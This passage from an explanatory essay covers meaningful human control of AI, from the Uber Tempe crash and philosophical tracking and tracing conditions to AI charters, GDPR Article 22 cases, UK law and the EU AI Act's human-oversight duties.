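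The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and attributed contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her share of responsibility against the company's. The tracing condition would not have settled this either, because it requires at least one person with the right understanding but gives no rule for dividing responsibility among several.

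### Four properties that engineers can design for

"Moral reasons" and "proper understanding" are hard to turn into a specification. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) proposed four properties that are more concrete. The group of 13 included van den Hoven, engineers, computer scientists and designers. They illustrated the properties with two imagined systems. One is a self-driving car under constant supervision. The other is hiring software that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, without explaining its scores to applicants or the employer.

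Their first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which automated driving is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add the conditions in which it ought to work. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but people ought not to use it for that. Developers of the hiring software would have to consider both the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves. The AI must then stay within the domain. Uber's car arguably failed this requirement, because the company tested it on a public road that people could cross anywhere, although its designers had not considered jaywalkers.

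Second, people and AI systems need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. It is dangerous if a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, an employer, an applicant and the software may each use a different standard of "creativity", and nobody may notice if the software only produces a score.

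The third property limits responsibility to what a person can do. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager who has the final say over whom to hire, but only signs off on the software's recommendations, has authority without the ability to use it well. The operator in Tempe could brake or steer at any time and, in the NTSB's view, had long enough to do so. Whether she had enough ability therefore depends on whether a predictable loss of attention reduces it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think it does, since they list a driver's loss of situational awareness among the limits on her ability.

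Finally, there should be explicit links between what an AI system does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. People who make morally significant decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. When the system causes harm, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it. This requires logs of decisions about design, use and policy, which goes beyond the original tracing condition. In Tempe, the car's data and a camera facing the operator helped investigators reconstruct the crash, but such records do not show that anyone felt responsible beforehand.

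Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may not be either. Each property is a matter of degree, and determining how much is enough requires a detailed study of the particular case. The group brainstormed the properties from the two conditions and did not test them on a working system. The properties are most useful as a list of things to examine, and are not enough on their own to certify a car.

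### Whose reasons should count

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose. A system need not always follow its operator if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. For example, an automated car should follow society's traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not its driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

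This becomes a problem when people disagree. Suppose a minister wants to spend less on housing support, the benefits office wants to clear its backlog, and claimants want someone to read their payslips. Software that refuses every doubtful claim would follow the minister's reasons and ignore the claimants'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. This seems right, but it means an engineer cannot apply the condition until someone settles what may be a political dispute.

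In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) developed the tracking condition for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They arrange reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour. If a car steers right, the nearest reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway, followed by her plan to go home, her plan to go to bed early, and her goal of doing well at work. Nearer reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action. Companies, societies and states can also have reasons, so several parties can control a car at once.

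This ordering helps designers notice whose reasons they have left out. A car that obeys every command from its driver but ignores speed limits tracks her reasons and not society's. However, the ordering does not determine which reasons should prevail, so designers still need a view about who is entitled to decide what. The speed limit should override the driver's wish to hurry even though it is the more distant reason, but few people would want the state to choose her destination.

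A related worry is that the account is too permissive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon satisfies both conditions because it responds to his bad reasons and he understands what he is doing. They answer the worry by treating control as only one requirement of ethical technology. On this view, the commander lacks a justification for the attack.

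### What kind of reason

Herman Veluwenkamp, who helped formulate the four properties, objects that the word "reason" is ambiguous in the tracking condition. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, which on one influential view is a combination of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but the weather gives her no normative reason to do so. Veluwenkamp points out that later work on tracking often describes reasons as intentions or plans, which are much closer to motivating reasons.

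The two readings can lead to different verdicts on the same machine. Uber's designers intended the car to leave emergency braking to the operator, and it did, so in that respect it tracked their motivating reasons. But the woman in the road was a normative reason to brake, regardless of what anyone had intended, and the car did not respond to it.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should concern normative reasons, because guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. A drug addict with an irresistible craving has a motivating reason to take the drug, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide one. But she lacks guidance control because she cannot act on her normative reasons, the facts that count against taking it. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it should use the same kind of reason.

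This repair creates another problem. Some writers use tracking to identify who is responsible, assuming that the person whose reasons a system follows is the one in control. But under classical utilitarianism and many related theories, a normative reason does not belong to anyone in particular. If braking would save a life, that is equally a reason for the engineer, the operator and the regulator, so the car's response to it cannot show which of them is responsible.

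Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could reject these moral theories, which would be a drawback because many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that task to tracing. He prefers the last option.

This change is hard to reconcile with the example of the commander, although it looks modest because the tracing condition already concerns which people had the relevant understanding. If the weapon must track normative reasons, it presumably fails in this case, because the facts count against an unlawful attack. The commander would then be fully responsible for the attack without having meaningful human control over the weapon. Defenders could accept this result, but they would have to give up or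 at least restrict the claim that meaningful control is compatible with bad ends.

### Whether anyone can measure it

The tracking condition requires a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so its defenders need to explain how to verify it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that no system has to respond perfectly, and that people should set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A robot in a hospital, for instance, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They do not propose numerical thresholds.

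Researchers have made more progress with tracing. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method that Calvert and colleagues had developed for automated driving. The method divides the system into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, and produces a score. Such a score could show that one design gives its operator more control than another, but someone would still have to decide what score is high enough.

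Calvert's 2025 preprint offers nine principles and a general framework for any autonomous technology. The framework starts with the technology and its user, then adds designers, trainers and the surroundings, and finally regulators and society. In this framework, control can improve as users and learning systems gain experience, or when people further from the technology's use decide to change the software, the training or the rules. The NTSB recommended a change of the second kind after the Tempe crash, when it asked Arizona to require developers to submit plans for managing operator inattention before testing their cars.

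One of the principles is redundancy, or built-in safeguards, which Calvert says the theory of meaningful human control had not previously included. The Tempe crash is a good argument for adding it, because the operator was supposed to compensate for the software's failures and there was no adequate safeguard against her own. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available during automated driving, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk.

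Calvert built his framework from existing literature and consultations with experts. He concedes that it captures tracking less easily than tracing, because the reasons a system must track come from many people, and developers must define and validate them separately for each system. Work on this problem continues at Delft, including Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

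Parts of tracking are fairly easy to test. Engineers could send a dummy across a test track, sometimes at a crosswalk and sometimes away from one, and record whether the car brakes each time. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have braked for the woman in Tempe more than four seconds before the impact, and such a test could check that claim. But engineers can only test for reasons they have thought of, and the designers of the original system had not considered jaywalkers.

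## Intergovernmental charters for human-centred AI

Governments have written charters that try to settle part of the question of which reasons civilian AI systems should follow. The earliest of the four main texts is the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, from March 2019. Two months later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, better known as the OECD AI Principles. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The fourth is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states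 and is separate from the European Union.

Japan's document is national, but the OECD's principles soon gained backing from countries outside the OECD. In June 2019 the G20 (2019), which includes China, India and Russia, declared its support for them.

| | Japan (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO (2021) | Council of Europe (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency | People decide for themselves how to use AI | Safeguards such as a capacity for "human agency and oversight" | Only humans may decide to cede control, and in limited contexts | Measures to "respect human dignity and individual autonomy" |
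| Oversight | Education, so that people do not depend too much on AI | Whatever is "appropriate to the context" | By individuals and by the public | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements" |
| Override | No specific requirement | Ways to ensure that harmful systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" | A human makes the final decision if the effects are hard to reverse | No specific requirement |
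| Responsibility | Developers, providers and users, depending on the issue | Those who build or run the system, according to their roles | "Physical persons" or "existing legal entities" | States must ensure "accountability and responsibility" |
| Legal force | None | None | None | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| Checks | No formal mechanism | Reviews and a database of national policies | National reports and readiness assessments | Reports to a conference of the parties |

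### Context or a fixed line

The OECD leaves most decisions about human oversight to whoever runs the AI system. Its 2019 text asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and the state of the art. The 2024 revision replaced "determination" with "agency and oversight" and added the clause on override. Both versions would sensibly let a company supervise a film recommender lightly and a medical device closely, but they also let the company judge what its own context requires.

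UNESCO is stricter than the OECD: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left, and its software ranks the patients who need it. Under the OECD text, the hospital would have to ask what safeguards suit an emergency ward, whereas UNESCO would have a doctor make the final decision. Neither text specifies how much time or information the doctor needs, so a doctor who approved the ranking without reading it might satisfy both.

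UNESCO's rule also seems to count against the loitering munition that chooses which radar vehicle to attack, but "as a rule" allows exceptions, and the text is not binding. The Council of Europe's treaty does not cover this case because it excludes national defence.

UNESCO says AI systems should not receive legal personality, which rules out solving Matthias's responsibility problem by holding the software itself liable for the harm. However, "existing legal entities" include companies and public bodies, so a hospital could accept liability for a bad ranking even if none of its staff understood the software. The patient's family could then sue the hospital, but the system would still fail the tracing condition.

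### How human review left the treaty

An early draft of the Council of Europe's treaty contained a much stronger requirement than any of these. Amoroso (2025) traces it through successive drafts in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*. The first draft, from June 2022, gave people a right to human review when an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights. It also gave them, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine.

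Negotiators had dropped the right to human review from the Council of Europe's draft treaty by July 2023, and the option of dealing with a human by that December. For a while they kept a reference to the "importance" of human review in brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed. They later removed that too. The Council's own Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly both asked for the treaty to include human review, without success.

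The negotiators met behind closed doors, so it is hard to establish who was responsible. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and that others conceded to secure signatures from outside Europe. This account would fit the American position in Geneva, but it relies on press reports and critics rather than on records of the negotiations.

Article 8 of the final treaty does require "oversight", but the Council of Europe (2024) explains in a report published with the treaty that the word can cover measures such as audits, regulators, ethical guidelines and public consultations. A government could adopt several of these without anyone looking at an individual decision. The report only "encourages" states to include human oversight among them.

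The report goes further in its commentary on Article 15, which requires "effective procedural guarantees" for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. These guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", with a person reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, that person should have the competence, training and authority to review it, which is roughly what the benefits clerk lacks. But the report is, by its own account, not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and Amoroso concludes from the word "should" that human oversight is preferred but not mandatory.

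He thinks the duty exists anyway, because human rights law requires states to actively protect people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. AI systems make errors that even their developers cannot foresee. People make different kinds of errors, so a person can often catch those an AI system makes. A state that lets software decide about rights without anyone in a position to catch its errors may therefore fail in its duty.

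Amoroso supports this with the claim that AI systems do not understand the meaning of what they process, which many would dispute. His argument can do without that claim, because it depends only on people and machines making different mistakes and on the person noticing the machine's. The clerk with her four seconds would not notice them. Amoroso accepts that oversight protects people only under the right conditions, including good design, competent staff and a suitable organisation. If he is right, the duty he derives is a duty to provide those conditions, and adding a signature to the process would not fulfil it.

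### Dignity, rights, wellbeing and social benefit

Japan's text presents AI as a key technology for dealing with an ageing population, labour shortages and rural depopulation. Its human-centred principles are partly a condition for gaining that benefit. According to the OECD policy database entry *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), they cover what each stakeholder "should keep in mind" for society to accept AI and use it properly. The principles also rest on values beyond social benefit. Global NAPs' *Japan* records seven principles and three basic values, with human dignity first, alongside diversity and sustainability.

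The OECD's first AI principle covers inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing, and sets a goal of "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". The second covers human rights, dignity and autonomy. According to the OECD, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, described the aim in 2024 as "innovation with humans at the centre".

UNESCO and the Council of Europe put dignity first and derive rights from it. For the Council of Europe, dignity means that AI should not reduce individuals to "mere data points", and autonomy means that people have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. Religious bodies defend dignity on their own grounds, while UNESCO and the Council of Europe appeal to human rights treaties in which governments have already accepted it.

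Whether human review is justified by wellbeing or by dignity matters if the benefits office's software does better without the clerk. Wellbeing alone would then favour removing the clerk, but a claimant could still appeal to dignity. But dignity does not obviously require a human reviewer. The office might respect the claimant well enough by explaining the refusal and giving her a fair chance to contest it, which is roughly as far as the treaty goes.

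### A treaty that is not yet in force

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but nobody else had done so by late October 2026. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, all three of the required member-state ratifications were still missing. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories at that time, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

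Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it. The effect of that setting is clearest in the rules on private companies. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts", but each state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its own AI Act.

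States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty also mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to be less effective because of how it treats private companies. He describes most of their activities as exempt. This is a slight overstatement, because states must address those activities in some way, but the treaty gives a reluctant government wide discretion over how.

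Governments may be slow to ratify the treaty because parliaments and ministries take time. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on an essay by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests a second reason. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and follow how states carry it out. Over time, the conference could develop shared expectations that limit what governments do at home, even though it is not a court and cannot impose penalties.

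Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but signing does not oblige a government to change how a benefits office works.

### Whether governments carry out the charters

If the treaty enters into force, each party will have to report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done. The conference will decide the format of these reports. States must also have effective domestic mechanisms to oversee compliance.

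The OECD and UNESCO rely on softer methods. A report to ministers (OECD, 2024) assessed how governments were implementing the OECD's Recommendation and presented their views of AI's main opportunities and risks. The OECD also collects national policies in an online database. Japan's entry, for example, came from the country's national contact point in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. Such an entry is good evidence that a policy exists and that somebody is in charge of it, but weak evidence that any office has changed how it makes decisions.

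UNESCO's main tool is a readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, institutions and skills and recommends improvements. It can expose gaps, such as the lack of a regulator able to investigate complaints. But a country can be ready to govern AI well and still let its officials approve the software's refusals without reading them. Someone would have to visit the offices, time the officials and check how often they overturn the software to find this out, and neither organisation's method includes that. Governments therefore know much more about which policies other countries have adopted than about what those policies have achieved.

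### The objection that "human-centred" is too vague

Critics object that a principle this general cannot forbid anything. The benefits office is a fair test, since the Council of Europe mentions distributing welfare benefits as a use of AI that could affect rights. Under the OECD text, the office could call the clerk's click a safeguard appropriate to the context. Under Japan's text, it could point out that people had decided to use the software. Even the treaty only requires states to "assess the need" for a ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, so a state could meet this requirement without banning anything.

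The treaty also lets states "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report confirms that existing laws may be enough. A government satisfied with its laws could therefore ratify the treaty and change very little.

The treaty's drafters reply that they made the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. A rule written in 2019 for software that scores claims might not have fitted the chatbots that answered claimants five years later. The drafters also did not intend to create new human rights. In their view, existing human rights law already supplies much of the content, and the treaty helps states apply it to AI.

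The objection is also too sweeping. UNESCO states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is definite enough for anyone to tell when a government ignores it. Under Article 14 of the treaty, if the benefits office's software can significantly affect human rights, the state would have to ensure that the office documents how it uses the software, that claimants get enough information to contest a refusal, and that they can complain to a competent authority. An office that sent refusals with no explanation would presumably breach this.

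But the critics are right about human control. The treaty's specific duties concern information and complaints, and they apply after the decision. None of the four texts sets a minimum for what the clerk must know or how long she must look before she clicks.

### The objection that it is too narrow

Other critics find "human-centred" clear enough but think it leaves out too much. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse, for example, have argued that the ethics of AI should take account of animals. Software that runs a poultry shed could raise output by crowding the hens more tightly, which would be terrible for them. It could still be human-centred in every ordinary sense, because the farmer understands it and can switch it off, customers get cheaper eggs, and no human right is at stake.

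The charters are less exclusively concerned with humans than the phrase "human-centred" suggests. Japan's basic values include sustainability, the OECD mentions the planet, and UNESCO's core values include the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems. The treaty's preamble encourages states to consider risks to the environment. These provisions answer the objection to human-centredness better for forests and rivers than for hens, because hens kept in sheds are not part of any ecosystem that people are trying to protect.

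The charters set a minimum. The treaty expressly allows states to grant wider protection, and laws against cruelty to animals apply whether a farmer or a computer controls the shed. But these laws help animals only where they exist and cover ordinary farming. A government that treated a charter as a complete list of what matters would overlook farm animals.

The same worry applies to AI systems themselves, if any ever have interests. UNESCO would deny them legal personality, and the Council of Europe warns against treating them as human in ways that interfere with human dignity. Someone who thinks a future system might suffer could see these clauses as deciding its status in advance.

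Intergovernmental charters appear to leave open whether an AI system can suffer. UNESCO's clause concerns who is responsible for harm, which is a different question from who can suffer it. A baby can be wronged but cannot be held responsible, and the same might be true of a machine. Many countries already protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons, and a state that came to believe an AI system could suffer could protect it in the same way.

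## Human involvement in European and British law

European data protection law requires more of the benefits clerk than the intergovernmental charters do, because a refusal can be unlawful if she took no real part in it. Courts and regulators have therefore had to examine what reviewers do.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example.

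An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee's click were enough to exempt a refusal, an office could avoid the rule by having staff click to confirm each one. European regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines that they revised in February 2018. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the guidelines require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

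In 2019 Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), added that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019)). The clerk has the authority to grant a claim, but she cannot assess one in four seconds with only a score.

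The rule gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. If a person takes a meaningful part in a decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the claimant loses the right to demand human intervention. She may also lose her right to information about the system's logic, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confined to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally takes the decision. The Austrian data protection authority had read the right to information more broadly in 2020.

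### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam court gave that reading in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023, on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then had to agree to close an account. The district court had accepted this as human intervention in March 2021, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

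The Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of three drivers. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, and that internal rules required staff to consider facts beyond the software's findings. But Uber did not explain how the staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

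The fourth driver lost this part of his case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court thought this made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

The court held only that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team examined the software's findings before approving them. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs evidence of what they did. An interview with the driver is useful but imperfect evidence, because a manager can interview a driver after making up her mind, and a reviewer who never speaks to him may still study his trip records carefully. But an interview lets the driver supply a fact that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour.

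The drivers also wanted to know how the systems worked. In 2021 the district court had ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). On appeal, the court required enough information for drivers to understand or challenge a decision, including the factors considered and their weight at an aggregate level. Both companies claimed that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found that withholding everything was disproportionate. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties (ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

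In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case followed a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without human involvement. Uber replied that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*).

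### When a score is already the decision

Uber ran both the software and the review. Often, though, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate the probability that she will, for example, repay a loan. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers,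 not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score could itself be a "decision" under Article 22. The term is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The court also had to consider whether the score significantly affected OQ, given that a bank still had to act on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score plays a determining role, and the agency has already made a decision by producing it.

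The court also worried that dividing the work between two companies would leave OQ without the protection of Article 22 if only the bank counted as making a decision. She would be unable to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court therefore treated such scoring as prohibited unless an exception applies, and left the German court to decide whether national law provided one.

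It did not define "strongly", and the share of refusals is an imperfect guide to how much a decision depends on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores because its staff look only at the score. A second bank also refuses 98%, but its staff read every application and nearly always reach the same conclusion because the scores are accurate. The score determines the outcome only at the first bank. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know what happens when a score is wrong, which would also be the question under the tracking condition.

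Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly linked the ruling to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). On that reading, the benefits office could not defend itself simply by saying that the clerk has the final say. If she confirms nearly every proposed refusal because the software proposed it, the software's output may already be the decision.

### The British test

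Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

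The definition resembles the one in the European guidelines, but its consequences differ. In the EU, a significant decision taken solely by software is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain it is generally lawful if the organisation informs the person, lets her make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the British change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

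The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
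- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designer never considers the individual case, and merely entering the data does not count either. The ICO does accept the involvement of a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness.

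The draft lists housing support among decisions with legal effects, so it covers the benefits office if the office is in Britain. The clerk fails at least two criteria, because she has no training in the software's limitations and does not look at the file. But the office could keep the arrangement if it told claimants about it, gave those who objected a proper human review, and had a further legal basis for any decisions that rested on sensitive data.

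Under the guidance, occasional spot checks are also insufficient, because the unchecked decisions receive no human involvement. The clerk's colleague who reads fifty refused files a week therefore does not meet the legal test. That test concerns whether a person took part in deciding the individual claimant's case, whereas Baum and Laux's overseer is meant to reduce the risk from the system as a whole. An office that needs to do both may need people in both roles.

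With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State may specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful under British law. A minister could use this power to require reviewers to see the full file, or to declare that the clerk's click is enough. The second use would put the clerk in control only by legal definition, an approach that Abbink and colleagues reject.

The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision is therefore not entirely automated if a person could have intervened, even if nobody did.

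Under the general test, organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence reported in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, and the ICO intends it to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### From ethics guidelines to Article 14

While data protection law addresses human involvement in decisions about individuals, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses product design, requiring companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. Its direct precursor was *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019.

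The voluntary guidelines put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements, and allowed organisations to meet it with people in the loop, on the loop or in command. They described having a person in every decision as impossible or undesirable in many cases, and called for more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. They also mentioned the power to override a system and the choice not to use it in a particular situation.

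The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act made oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Under the proposal, overseers were to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, but under the final text they are to "properly understand" only the "relevant" ones. The weaker requirement was sensible, given the limits on inspecting neural networks that Matthias described.

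The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

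Article 14 then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to software that ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | For example, in a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the tool is unreliable for people returning from long career breaks, and can see if it starts rejecting most of them |
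| Remain aware of automation bias | A notice or training reminds her that a low score can make a good application look weak |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "62" is a percentage, a rank or a predicted performance rating |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | She can stop the ranking before it sends any more rejections |

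The second item is unusual because it brings a concept from psychology, automation bias, into a statute. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware that they may have this bias, and a recruiter may know about it and still defer to the score. The last item, on stopping the system, is more useful for machinery than for administrative decisions. Stopping an industrial robot can prevent an injury, but stopping the hiring tool does nothing for applicants already rejected.

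An additional rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Uber also required two reviewers to agree, but this did not persuade the Court of Appeal. Separate checks matter because a second officer who sees that the first has confirmed a match may assume that he checked it properly.

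This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Two checks take time, and the police may need to act quickly. But a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### Who has to make oversight work

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, while Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. An employer that buys a hiring tool must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk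 system to make or help make decisions about them.

This division makes some sense because only the provider can add an override button or explain how it tested the tool, and only the employer can choose the recruiter and give her authority. Problems arise when one party causes poor oversight but the duty falls on the other.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to such an asymmetry. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but may never meet the recruiter. Her employer decides how many applications she must process, whether her manager questions every override, and whether she sees the score before the CV. Any of these could matter more than a warning on the screen. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, although the "support" an employer owes its overseers arguably includes enough time.

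### A hiring tool under all three laws

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. Software scores them and passes the 200 highest-scoring to a recruiter, who reads each one carefully. The other 1,800 applicants receive an automatic rejection.

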